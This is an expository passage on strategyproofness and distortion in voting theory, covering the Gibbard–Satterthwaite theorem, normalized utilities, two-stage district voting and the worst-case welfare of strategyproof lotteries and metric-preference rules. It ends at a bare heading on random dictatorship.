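# Strategyproofness and distortion in multi-stage voting

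## Manipulation, welfare loss and voting in stages

Strategyproofness and distortion are two standards for judging voting rules in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. Its distortion measures how much worse the winner can be, in the worst case, than the best candidate for the voters as a whole. The two standards conflict even in a single election, and many decisions are made in stages. Districts, committees or member states each choose a candidate, and a further step picks the winner from those candidates. Voting in stages discards information, which makes low distortion harder to get, and it changes what voters can achieve by misreporting their preferences.

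### Manipulation

Three voters choose among candidates a, b and c by plurality, the rule that elects whoever has the most first places. Ties go to the candidate earlier in the alphabet. Voter 1 puts a first and voter 2 puts b first. Voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a. If she votes honestly, the three candidates tie and a, her least favorite, wins. If she puts b first instead, b wins by two votes to one. Conitzer and Walsh give this example in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. They call her move "manipulation" as a technical term, without suggesting that she has done anything wrong.

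Asking voters for scores instead of first choices does not prevent manipulation. In range voting, each voter scores every candidate, say from 0 to 1, and the candidate with the highest total wins. A voter who honestly gives her second choice 0.9 may make that candidate beat her favourite, whereas her favourite may win if she dishonestly gives the second choice 0.

Formally, let n voters choose among m candidates, and write vᵢ(c) for the value that voter i places on candidate c. Let v₋ᵢ stand for the reports of everyone except i. A rule f is strategyproof if, for every voter i, every true vᵢ, every possible misreport vᵢ′ and every v₋ᵢ,

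vᵢ( f(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ) ≥ vᵢ( f(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ) ).

The inequality must hold whatever the other voters report, so an honest voter doesn't need to know or guess their reports. For a rule that uses a lottery, expected values replace values on both sides.

Conitzer and Walsh list several drawbacks of tactical voting. They acknowledge that when supporters of a minor party desert it to avoid wasting their votes, as they often do, the winner may be the same one a runoff would have produced. But a candidate whom most voters like can lose merely because everyone expects a poor showing, and afterwards nobody can tell from the ballots how popular that candidate really was. Well-informed voters cast more effective ballots than badly informed ones, and everybody puts effort into tactics that could have gone elsewhere. Tactical voting also matters especially for measuring welfare, because a guarantee derived for honest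 ballots is worth little if voters have reason not to cast them.

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that manipulation was unavoidable. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved this for all nontrivial voting systems that don't use chance, and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. Their result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, is that any deterministic, strategyproof rule with three or more possible winners is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners. Collecting scores instead of rankings does not avoid this result, as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018) point out in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*.

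A proof for two voters, along lines due to Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg, shows why a dictator arises. It assumes that voters rank the candidates without ties. With voter 1's ballot fixed, the "menu" is the set of candidates whom voter 2 can make win by casting some ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, voter 2 must always get her favourite from the menu, since otherwise she would cast the ballot that elects that candidate. Similar reasoning shows that a candidate whom both voters rank first wins, that the menu always includes voter 1's first choice, and that the menu depends only on that choice and not on the rest of voter 1's ballot.

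Suppose that when voter 1 puts x first, the menu contains x and y but not z. Let voter 1's true order be x, z, y, and let voter 2 put z first and y second. Voter 2 cannot get z, so y wins. If voter 1 had put z first, z would have won because both voters ranked it first. Voter 1 prefers z to y and so gains by lying, which contradicts strategyproofness. Every menu must therefore contain either voter 1's first choice alone or all the possible winners, and a similar argument shows that it cannot be one kind for some of voter 1's rankings and the other kind for others. Voter 1 is the dictator if the menu always contains only voter 1's first choice, and voter 2 is the dictator if it always contains every possible winner. Induction extends the result to more voters.

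Relaxing any one of the theorem's conditions allows other strategyproof rules. With only two candidates, a majority vote is strategyproof. If the candidates lie on a left-to-right line and every voter prefers candidates nearer to their own favourite on either side, electing the median voter's favourite is strategyproof too. Rules may also use chance, but Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that when voters submit rankings, allowing lotteries adds only a limited family of strategyproof rules.

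### Distortion

A dictatorship is plainly unfair. How bad it is for the voters in total is a separate question, and it needs a measure. Write SW(c) for the social welfare of candidate c, the sum of vᵢ(c) over all voters. The distortion of a rule f is

dist(f) = sup over all v of [ max over c of SW(c) ] / SW( f(v) ),

that is, the largest factor, over all possible elections, by which the best candidate's welfare exceeds the winner's. A value of 1 is perfect. A lottery enters with its expected welfare, and where voters have costs instead of values, the winner's cost goes on top of the fraction and the lowest achievable cost below. (Some papers report the inverse, so that a rule guaranteeing a third of the best welfare has a distortion of 3.)

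Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced distortion for votes among autonomous agents, which unlike people usually assign an exact utility to each candidate. They were concerned that an election decided by rankings loses those utilities. The main argument for having people rank candidates is that they find it easier to compare two options than to put a number on each. Rules that use only rankings are ordinal, and rules that use numerical values or positions are cardinal.

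The following example of welfare loss is adapted from *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021). Out of 100 voters, 50 rank a above b and 50 rank b above a. The ballots are tied, so suppose the rule elects a. Each voter divides a total value of 1 between the candidates, but the ballots don't show these values. The voters who prefer a are nearly indifferent and give each candidate about 0.5, while those who prefer b give b the full 1. Then SW(a) is about 25 and SW(b) about 75, so electing b would have produced about three times as much welfare.

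These values are the worst for a that fit the rankings. Each voter who prefers a must give a at least half of their value, so a's total is at least 25, and since all the values add up to 100, b's total is at most 75. Electing b would have been no safer, because reversing the roles of a and b in this example gives the same loss. A coin toss does better in the worst case. Its expected welfare is 50 whatever the values are, so the best outcome's welfare is at most 1.5 times as high.

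The extreme values in this example are typical of worst cases when each voter has a total value of 1 to divide among the candidates. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* that, for any set of rankings and any way of choosing the winner, the worst case occurs when each voter splits the 1 equally among some number of top-ranked candidates and gives the rest nothing. In the example above, that number is two for the voters who prefer a and one for those who prefer b. Distortion therefore describes the worst case that the ballots allow, and how often real electorates come near such values is an empirical question.

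### Making utilities comparable

Giving every voter the same total utility was a convention, but some convention is needed to add utilities across voters. In the standard theory, a voter's utilities represent their choices between lotteries. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change those choices, so 1 and 0 describe the same voter as 1,000,000 and 0. Without a common scale, the sum would be meaningless because one voter with large numbers could outweigh all the others.

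Researchers normalize voters' values in two ways. Unit-sum normalization rescales each voter's values to add up to 1, and unit-range normalization rescales them to run from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best. Ebadian and colleagues say unit-sum is more widely used. The choice can change which candidate counts as best. For example, if two of five voters value only a, and the other three value b and c about equally and a not at all, then a's unit-range total is 2, while b and c have about 3 each. Under unit-sum, each of the three voters splits a total of 1 between b and c, so b and c have about 1.5 each and a, still at 2, is best.

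One objection is that normalized welfare is an artefact of the scale. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, who use unit-range, raise it themselves and concede that their normalization is "arguably ad hoc". They observe that adding values is natural when money changes hands, because the values are in dollars, but that an election has no such unit. They defend their normalization by appeal to range voting, which would elect the candidate with the highest sum of 0-to-1 values if everybody scored honestly. Anyone who finds range voting sensible has therefore already accepted that sum as the thing to maximize. Range voting does not clearly instruct voters to give their worst candidate 0 and their best candidate 1, but they reply that "score from 0 to 1" makes no sense without some such instruction, and that theirs is the most natural one.

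Adding up the numbers assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to every voter, and that defence shows only that the yardstick is familiar. Economists have also tried to derive the 0-to-1 sum, known as relative utilitarianism, from axioms. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) lists three such derivations, by Karni, by Dhillon and Mertens, and by Segal. These come with their own conditions. Dhillon and Mertens assume that the alternatives include the best and the worst each person could face, which is hardly true of a ballot with three moderate politicians. Axioms that single out the unit-range sum also cannot justify the unit-sum one, since the two sums can be highest for different candidates.

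*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), by Haris Aziz, adds more practical reasons for normalizing utilities. Normalization stops a voter from outweighing the others by reporting enormous utilities. There is also little hope of proving any reasonable guarantee when utilities are unbounded, a reason Aziz calls somewhat "self-serving". Normalization does not answer an older criticism, which goes back to Lionel Robbins in the 1930s, that one person's utility cannot be compared with another's.

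Metric preferences avoid the rescaling. Voters and candidates are points in a space whose axes might run from liberal to conservative or from libertarian to authoritarian, and a voter's cost for a candidate is the distance between them. A candidate's social cost is the total distance from all voters, and the best candidate is the one with the lowest social cost. All distances share one unit, but the model still involves comparison between persons because it assumes that a given distance hurts every voter equally.

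The model adds the triangle inequality, the condition that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Rankings then carry more information than they do when values are unrestricted. If voter i prefers a to b, then i is at least as close to a as to b. The distance from a to b is at most the distance from a to i plus the distance from i to b, and so at most twice the distance from i to b. Every voter who ranks a above b is therefore at least half the a–b distance away from b, so the ballot gives some numerical information about the voter's distance from b even though it contains no numbers.

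### Districts and representatives

In a United States presidential election, each state declares a winner, and the final count weights the states roughly by size. In 2016 Hillary Clinton received 48.2% of the popular vote and Donald Trump 46.1%, but Trump became president. In 2000 Al Gore won the popular vote, but George W. Bush became president. Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris (2019) use such elections in *The distortion of distributed voting* to motivate their study of how much welfare can be lost when voters are divided into districts. The two elections show that this division can change the winner, but they are not enough to determine the welfare loss, because the popular vote counts first choices and doesn't measure how strongly voters held them.

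Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2023), in *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting*, set out the general form. The n voters belong to k separate districts; when the districts are equal, each has λ voters and n = kλ. A two-stage mechanism consists of two rules:

1. An in-district rule takes the reports of a district's voters and returns one candidate, the district's representative.
2. An over-districts rule takes the representatives, and nothing else about the voters, and returns one of them as the winner.

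Some variants allow the second rule to elect a candidate who represents no district. In all of them, a district's representative depends only on the reports inside that district, so the same reports produce the same representative even in another election with different voters elsewhere. Distortion compares the winner with the best candidate for all n voters, regardless of district.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example of seven voters. Each voter's values sum to 1, and the three districts, here of unequal size, have weights of 3, 2 and 2 in the final count.

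| District (weight) | Voter | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (3) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| First (3) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| First (3) | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second (2) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second (2) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third (2) | 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Third (2) | 7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All | | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Candidate a is far ahead in total value. Whether a wins depends on the procedure:

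| Procedure | Winner | Best welfare divided by winner's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| One vote, honest scores | a | 1 |
| One vote, plurality with honest ballots | b | about 2.3 |
| One vote, voter 2 as dictator | c | about 2.8 |
| Three districts, honest scores inside each | c | about 2.8 |

Plurality fails because it counts only first places, three for b and two each for a and c. It ignores that voters 4 and 5 care only about a, and that four of the other five voters value a only slightly less than their favourites. For voter 1, the gap is somewhat larger.

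A dictator causes welfare loss for a different reason. The rule may have everyone's scores, but it cannot use them all without giving some voter a reason to misreport. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof rule that lets any of the three candidates win must have a dictator, who is fixed before anyone votes. Naming voter 4 would have happened to give a good outcome, but naming voter 2 does not, and the rule ignores the other six voters' scores.

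In the last row, all scores are available and all voters are honest. The first district sends c, which beats a by 1.2 to 1.1, the second sends a, and the third sends b. c then wins the election because the first district has a weight of 3. The second stage receives only three names and three weights, and these would have been the same if voters 4 and 5 had preferred a only slightly. This bottleneck of representatives remains even if every district has full information about its own voters. Using plurality instead of scores inside the districts also elects c, so the separate losses do not simply add up.

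Voter 1 has a reason to lie about her scores in the district version. Honest scoring elects c, her least preferred candidate. If she claims to value only b, the first district's totals become 0.8 for a, 1.2 for b and 1.0 for c. Candidate b, her favourite, then represents two districts with a combined weight of 5 and wins. Normalization does not prevent this, because her false scores also add up to 1.

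Research on distortion has mostly dealt with missing information, while related work on "approximate mechanism design" has dealt with incentives, measuring how much welfare a rule must give up to be strategyproof. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2020), in *Approximate mechanism design for distributed facility location*, call the two measures "two sides of the same coin", since both are worst-case ratios and differ only in the cause of the loss. They studied the two together for voters who are placed on a line and divided into districts. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2021), in *The Distortion of Distributed Metric Social Choice*, extended the setting to general spaces, districts of unequal size and other measures of cost, but assumed that voters report honestly. They listed the design of strategyproof two-stage mechanisms with low distortion as one open direction. Such a mechanism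 must give no voter in any district a reason to lie, and the question is how close to the best candidate its choice is guaranteed to be.

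## One vote with unrestricted preferences: what strategyproofness costs

Suppose there are no districts and voters may value the candidates in any way. If everyone gave honest scores, electing the candidate with the highest total would have a distortion of 1. Strategyproof rules have much higher distortion, and how much higher depends mainly on whether they may use chance. Most known results give orders of growth. A distortion "of order nm" lies between two fixed multiples of nm once the numbers of voters and candidates are large.

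### Deterministic rules

A dictatorship does worst when the dictator is almost indifferent and all the other voters strongly prefer the same other candidate. Under unit-sum normalization, suppose the dictator values all m candidates almost equally, with the favourite, x, worth about 1/m. Suppose each of the other n − 1 voters assigns a value of 1 to another candidate, y. Then x wins with a total welfare of about 1/m, while y would have given about n − 1 + 1/m. The ratio of y's welfare to x's is m(n − 1) + 1. It can't be larger, because the dictator always values their favourite at 1/m or more, and no other voter can value y at more than 1. With five candidates and 1,000 voters, the ratio is 4,996.

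*On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Bhaskar and Ghosh, 2018) proves that no deterministic strategyproof rule has distortion of lower order than nm under unit-sum normalization, even if voters submit full scores. For three or more candidates, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem explains why, since it shows that a strategyproof rule that can elect every candidate is a dictatorship. A rule that can never elect some candidate has no finite distortion, because the voters may all value only that candidate. Under unit-range normalization, the dictator's favourite counts for 1 by definition, so the worst factor falls to n.

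Plurality with honest ballots has a distortion of order m² under unit-sum, however many voters there are. At least n/m voters rank the winner first, and each gives it a value of at least 1/m, so its total value is at least n/m². No candidate's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m². It can reach about m²/2. Suppose the first places are split evenly among all candidates except y, and w wins the tie. The voters who rank w first are nearly indifferent among all the candidates, while the rest give just over half their value to their favourite and just under half to y. Then w has a total of about n/m² and y has about n/2.

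No deterministic rule can improve on order m² with rankings alone, according to the survey of earlier results in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023). With five candidates, plurality loses at most a factor of 25, compared with thousands for the dictatorship. But that guarantee depends on honest ballots, and plurality gives voters reasons to vote dishonestly.

### Which lotteries are strategyproof

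Gibbard's 1977 theorem identifies every strategyproof lottery that uses only rankings. Each one is a mixture of strategyproof rules that are either unilateral or duple, meaning that it draws one of these rules with probabilities fixed in advance and then applies it. A unilateral rule uses the ballot of one fixed voter; for instance, it might elect each of voter 4's top two candidates with probability 1/2. A duple rule can elect only one of two fixed candidates, as in a majority vote between a and b.

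Such mixtures are strategyproof because no voter can influence the draw, and voting honestly is best under every rule that might be drawn. The hard part of the theorem is proving that no other rules are strategyproof. The theorem assumes that voters are never indifferent between two candidates.

The most useful lotteries of this kind are point-voting schemes. A point-voting scheme has fixed probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₘ that add up to 1. It draws a voter at random and elects that voter's t-th choice with probability pₜ. Setting p₁ = 1 gives random dictatorship, and setting every pₜ to 1/m gives a random candidate. A voter's ballot matters only if they are drawn, and then it only decides which candidate gets which probability. Voters therefore do best by ranking honestly, which gives the largest probability to their favourite, the next largest to their second choice, and so on. For example,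 if the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a drawn voter who values the candidates at 1, 0.8 and 0 gets an expected value of 0.74 from an honest ballot and 0.70 from one that swaps the top two.

Salvador Barberà showed in the 1970s that every strategyproof lottery on rankings that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike is a mixture of point-voting and supporting-size schemes. A supporting-size scheme draws two candidates at random and elects one of them with a probability that depends on how many voters prefer it to the other.

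Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that requiring symmetry does not worsen the best possible worst-case guarantee. Randomly shuffling the names of the voters and candidates before applying a strategyproof rule makes the rule symmetric. The shuffled rule's guarantee is at least as good as the original's, because it averages over elections in which the original guarantee already held. Anyone looking for the best possible guarantee therefore need only consider these two families.

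### Values from 0 to 1

Under unit-range utilities, electing a random candidate has distortion of order m. Every voter gives some candidate a 1, so the average candidate has welfare at least n/m, while the best has at most n. Random dictatorship also has distortion of order m. A majority vote between two random candidates has higher distortion, of order m².

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a better lottery. It elects a random candidate with probability 3/4. Otherwise, it draws a random voter and elects one of that voter's top √m candidates at random. It guarantees at least 0.37·m^(−3/4) of the best welfare, so its distortion is at most of order m^(3/4).

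The lottery depends only on the rankings, so it stays the same if some of a voter's values move up or down without changing order. Moving them in one of the two directions always makes the welfare ratio worse or leaves it the same. In the worst case, therefore, every value is close to 0 or 1, as if each voter approved the candidates down to some point in their ranking and rejected the rest.

Consider a lottery that half the time elects a random candidate, and otherwise picks a random voter and elects a random candidate from that voter's top k. Let x be the best candidate and t the share of voters who approve x, so x's welfare is about tn.

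- If at least half of x's supporters have x in their top k, x wins with probability at least t/(4k), which guarantees that fraction of the best welfare. The random candidate separately guarantees a fraction of 1/(2mt). One of these grows with t and the other shrinks, and the larger of the two is always at least of order 1/√(mk).
- If most of x's supporters rank x below their top k, each of them approves more than k candidates. The average candidate then has a welfare of at least tnk/(2m), so the random candidate guarantees a fraction of order k/m.

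Setting k = √m gives the m^(−3/4) guarantee, which is limited by the first case. Shortening the list to k = m^(1/3) raises the guarantee to m^(−2/3), the value in both cases, so the distortion is of order m^(2/3).

Lee (2013), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, introduced this shorter list and announced the m^(2/3) bound. But Lee's paper combines the list with random dictatorship instead of a random candidate, and that version does not achieve the bound. In a counterexample, the candidates other than x are split into two halves, P and Q. A share m^(−1/6) of the voters each approve m^(1/3) candidates from Q and also x, whom they rank just below those candidates. Everyone else approves one candidate from P, ranks others from P next, and puts x last. If the approvals are spread evenly, x has a welfare of about n·m^(−1/6) but can never win, and the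 expected welfare of the winner is only about 4n/m. The loss is of order m^(5/6), which is worse than the m^(3/4) that Lee set out to improve. The error in Lee's proof is an exponent with the wrong sign in the last case.

In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) describe Lee's method with a random candidate instead of the random dictator, and credit Filos-Ratsikas with a detailed 2015 proof. The calculation above confirms that this version works.

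No strategyproof lottery on rankings can improve on order m^(2/3). The electorate that Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use to prove this is easiest to follow with numbers. Let there be 1,001 candidates, one of whom is z, and 1,100 voters:

- 1,000 voters each have a different favourite among the other 1,000 candidates. They value everyone else at almost 0 and rank z last.
- 100 voters each approve a different block of ten candidates and put z eleventh, also with a value close to 1.

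Candidate z has welfare of about 100, and every other candidate has about 2, so a good rule would have to elect z fairly often. But a symmetric strategyproof rule that uses one ballot can't give z a better chance than it gives any candidate ranked above z on that ballot, because the voter would then gain by swapping the two. The chance of electing z is therefore at most 1/11 on each of the 100 ballots and 1/1,001 on each of the others, or less than 1% overall. A rule that compares two random candidates includes z with probability only 2/1,001. The expected welfare is therefore at most about 3 out of a possible 100. The same construction with m^(2/3) voters of the second type and blocks of m^(1/3) candidates gives the general limit, and copying every voter extends it to larger electorates.

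### Can scores help?

The argument about z doesn't depend on ballots containing only rankings, so it also covers rules that use the scores on a single randomly drawn ballot. It doesn't cover strategyproof rules that combine several voters' scores, which nobody has fully described. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen showed only that no such rule guarantees 94% of the best welfare.

In one example, three voters choose among candidates A, B and C. Voter 1 values B at 1, A at 0.7 and C at 0. Voter 2 values B at 1, A at 0.8 and C at 0. Voter 3 values C at 1, A at 0.8 and B at 0. A has the highest total value at 2.3, followed by B with 2 and C with 1. To guarantee 94% of the highest total, the rule must elect A with a probability of at least 0.54, so voter 1's expected value is at most 0.838. If voter 1 claims that A is worth almost nothing, B has the highest reported total. To meet the guarantee, the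 rule must then elect B with a high enough probability that voter 1's expected value is at least 0.88, so voter 1 gains by lying.

A limit of 94% leaves a very wide gap when m is large. The same paper has a stronger result for ballots that allow ties, where no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than a fraction of order log log m / log m. But this result requires at least n^(⌊√n⌋+2) candidates, vastly more than the number of voters. Lee regards the question as settled for scores as well, but on the false premise that every strategyproof rule ignores scores.

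A counterexample is the quadratic lottery for three candidates, due to Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz. It draws a random voter and uses the value α that this voter gives their second choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first choice wins with probability (4 − α²)/6, the second with probability (1 + 2α)/6, and the third with probability (1 − α)²/6. A voter whose true value is α but who reports α′ has an expected utility of (4 − α′² + α + 2αα′)/6, which is highest when α′ = α, so voters do best by reporting honestly even though their scores affect the result.

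Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that, with three candidates and many voters, the best strategyproof lottery on rankings guarantees between 61.6% and 64.1% of the best welfare. In the same setting, a mixture of the quadratic lottery and random dictatorship guarantees more than 66%. No comparable method is known to help much when there are many candidates.

### Values that sum to 1

Random dictatorship has constant distortion when preferences are spatial, but Gkatzelis and colleagues list its distortion under unit-sum as order m^(3/2), which is worse than choosing a candidate at random. It does badly because it never elects a candidate who is nobody's first choice, even if many voters rank that candidate second. In one example, y is such a candidate and the other candidates form three equal groups. A fraction 1/√m of the voters give just over half their value to a favourite in group one and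 just under half to y. Each of the other voters has a favourite in group two and divides their value almost equally among that favourite and all the candidates in group three. Candidate y has a welfare of about n/(2√m) but never wins. The winner almost always comes from group two and, if the favourites are spread evenly across that group, has a welfare of only about 9n/m².

The harmonic rule, which Craig Boutilier, Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proposed, gives voters' lower choices a chance of winning. Half the time it elects a random candidate. Otherwise it draws a random voter and elects their t-th choice with probability 1/(t·Hₘ), where m is the number of candidates and Hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m is roughly log m. Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018), in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections*, pointed out that this rule is strategyproof. It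 is a point-voting scheme, and Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris later used such schemes in elections with districts.

The harmonic rule has a distortion of order √(m log m). The reason is that a voter's t-th choice can be worth at most 1/t to them, since t candidates are worth at least that much and all the values sum to 1. If each voter gives their t-th choice 1/t points, a candidate's points are therefore never less than the candidate's welfare. Let x be the best candidate, and compare x's points with n·√(log m / m):

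- If x has at least that many points, the part of the rule that draws a voter elects x with a probability of order 1/√(m log m).
- If x has fewer, x's welfare is also below n·√(log m / m). A random candidate has an expected welfare of n/m, which is smaller by a factor of at most √(m log m).

Not all of this loss is due to strategyproofness. Even with honest voters, no lottery based on rankings can achieve distortion better than order √m. Suppose √m candidates are each the favourite of an equal share of the voters. The rule must give at least one of them a probability of at most 1/√m. If that candidate's supporters value nobody else and all the other voters are nearly indifferent, the candidate's welfare is about n/√m, but the winner's expected welfare is at most about 2n/m.

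The 2024 paper by Ebadian and colleagues gives a rule with distortion of order √m, the stable lottery rule. It chooses small committees in which as many voters as possible have a highly ranked candidate. The rule is not strategyproof. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that every strategyproof rule on rankings has distortion at least √(m log m)/8, so none can match the stable lottery rule.

The proof shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a group of voters all place a candidate x at rank r and divide their value equally among their top r candidates, while everyone else is nearly indifferent and places x last. The group is just large enough to make x much better than the other candidates, so a rule with low distortion has to elect x fairly often. A point-voting scheme can do this only if it gives rank r a probability of at least 8/(r log m). The same holds for every rank up to about 2√(m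 / log m), because voters could have placed x at any of them. These minimum probabilities add up to at least 2, but the total cannot exceed 1. A point-voting scheme must fix the probability of each rank in advance, whereas a rule that need not be strategyproof can base its probabilities on the whole set of ballots.

For 1,000 candidates, the extra factor √(log m) is only about 2.6. Under unit-range, strategyproofness costs more:

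| Lottery on rankings | Unit-sum distortion | Unit-range distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with honest ballots | √m | √m |
| Best possible if strategyproof | √(m log m) | m^(2/3) |
| Harmonic rule | √(m log m) | m^(2/3)·(log m)^(1/3) |
| Random dictatorship | m^(3/2) | m |

Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the two normalizations differ because voters' total values can differ under unit-range, while a strategyproof rule can be assumed to treat all voters alike and so can't favour those with larger totals. This can't be the whole explanation, because the stable lottery rule uses only rankings, so it can't take the totals into account either, yet it achieves √m under both normalizations. The worst cases suggest a further reason. Under unit-sum, a voter's eleventh choice is worth at most 1/11 to them, so a scheme can safely give low ranks little probability, but under unit-range it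 can be worth almost as much as the first, as z was in the example above.

### The price compared with honest scores

Under unit-sum, requiring strategyproofness barely increases the distortion achievable by rules on rankings. The increase is much larger for rules that use scores. Honest scores would allow a distortion of 1, but Bhaskar and Ghosh prove that every strategyproof lottery has a distortion of at least order √m, even if it can use everyone's scores. The exact order for strategyproof lotteries on scores lies somewhere between √m and √(m log m). Bhaskar and Ghosh tried to close this gap with new "hyperspherical" lotteries, which behave quite differently from any strategyproof rule on rankings, but their proven bound is again √(m log m).

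With two candidates, a strategyproof rule gains nothing from scores, because voters care only about the chance that their favourite wins and would report whichever score raised it most. Bhaskar and colleagues found the best rule for this case under unit-sum. If a share s of the voters prefer candidate a, the rule elects a with probability (2s − s²)/(1 + 2s − 2s²). Its distortion is 1 + 2s − 2s², which peaks at 1.5 when the vote is tied. A candidate with 60% support wins only about 57% of the time, because the other 40% may care much more about the result.

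If voters were honest, very little information would be enough. In another method from the same paper, each voter gets a private random threshold between 0 and 1 and lists the candidates they value above it. A candidate worth 0.3 to a voter makes the list with probability 0.3, so the number of lists that include a candidate equals, on average, that candidate's welfare. With ten candidates and 100 million voters, the proven bound guarantees about 93% of the best welfare with near certainty. But a voter can gain by listing their favourite and leaving out its rivals, whatever the threshold is.

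The good strategyproof lotteries also often fail to elect a candidate whom all the voters like best. With 100 candidates, the harmonic rule elects the drawn voter's favourite with a probability of only about 10%, so a candidate who is every voter's favourite still loses about nine times out of ten. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2006) gives a new proof of Aanund Hylland's theorem that random dictatorship is the only strategyproof lottery on scores that satisfies a weak unanimity condition. Under unit-sum, adding that condition therefore raises the distortion from about √m to m^(3/2).

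Relaxing strategyproofness slightly can greatly reduce distortion. Bhaskar and Ghosh give a rule with distortion close to 1 under which a voter can gain at most a small amount δ, fixed in advance, by lying. They also study what happens when the rule elects the candidate with the highest total score and voters respond strategically. In an equilibrium, no voter can gain by changing only their own ballot. Some equilibria have arbitrarily high distortion, but those that voters reach through certain natural sequences of adjustments have distortion close to 1. The benefit of requiring strategyproofness therefore depends on whether voters would otherwise end up in the bad equilibria, which we can't determine from a worst-case bound.

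### Noisy ballots

All these worst cases depend on voters ranking candidates perfectly even when they are almost indifferent. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a voter who values a at u and b at v ranks a above b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u − v))). The higher the precision β, the more closely the rankings follow the values. Values lie between 0 and 1, and the number of voters tends to infinity.

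Noise makes rankings more informative about the intensity of preferences. In the earlier tied-vote example, half the voters were nearly indifferent between a and b, and the other half had a utility of 1 for b. In the noisy model, the nearly indifferent voters split about evenly. If β is 5, almost all the others rank b first, so b wins with about 75% of the votes.

This reverses the usual comparison between rules. Copeland's rule elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head majority contests. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them on each ballot. With exact rankings and unit-sum values, neither rule's distortion has a finite bound that holds for all numbers of voters. In the noisy model, the distortion of both is at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is about 5.1 for β = 5, however many candidates there are. Plurality does worse because similar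 candidates still split the vote, and its distortion is at least of order e^β or m, whichever is smaller.

Random dictatorship gains much less. Alipour and Goyal show that its distortion is at most m·e^β, and that it comes arbitrarily close to m in some electorates when β is large. This does not show an improvement over the m^(3/2) for exact ballots, because that figure is for unit-sum values, while the electorates that produce order m have values running from 0 to 1. For such values, random dictatorship already had distortion of order m without noise.

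The voters in this model make mistakes but don't lie. Copeland's rule and the Borda count are deterministic and have no dictator, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem voters can sometimes manipulate them. Their low distortion is therefore guaranteed only if voters are sincere, and the guarantee weakens as β rises and the ballots become more exact. Random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that Alipour and Goyal analyse, and its distortion still grows with the number of candidates.

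## One vote with spatial preferences: the gap between truthful and unrestricted rules

When voters and candidates are points in a space, the triangle inequality limits how bad a winner can be, so the lowest possible distortion stays constant as m grows. The rule receives only rankings and must do well in every space that could have produced them. If voters are honest, the best deterministic rule has a distortion of 3, and the best lottery has a distortion of a little over 2.1. Truthful lotteries can get close to 3, but truthful deterministic rules do far worse.

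### A fixed dictator

Let candidates x and y be 2 units apart. The dictator stands halfway between them and ranks x first, and the other n − 1 voters all stand at y. Candidate y has a social cost of 1, which is the dictator's distance from y. Candidate x is 1 unit from the dictator and 2 units from everyone else, so its social cost is 2n − 1. With 1,000 voters, the winner x therefore has 1,999 times the social cost of y, the best candidate.

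No election is worse than this one. Write SC(c) for the social cost of candidate c and d(i, c) for the distance between voter i and c. Let o be the best candidate and x the favourite of dictator i. Since i is at least as close to x as to o, the distance from o to x is at most 2d(i, o). Any other voter can reach x by way of o, so x costs them at most 2d(i, o) more than o does. For the dictator, x costs no more than o. Adding up gives

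SC(x) ≤ SC(o) + 2(n − 1)·d(i, o),

and since d(i, o) is at most SC(o), the distortion is at most 2n − 1.

With three or more candidates, a truthful deterministic rule on rankings cannot avoid this loss. If all voters are located at candidate c, their total distance to c is zero, so a rule with finite distortion must elect c whenever everyone ranks c first. Every candidate can therefore win. Every combination of rankings can also occur, because the distances between voters and candidates can take any values from 1 to 3. Such distances always satisfy the triangle inequality, since an indirect path from a voter to a candidate has at least three steps, each of length 1 or more. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a truthful deterministic rule with finite distortion must then be a dictatorship. With two candidates, a majority vote is truthful and has a distortion of 3.

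### Random dictatorship

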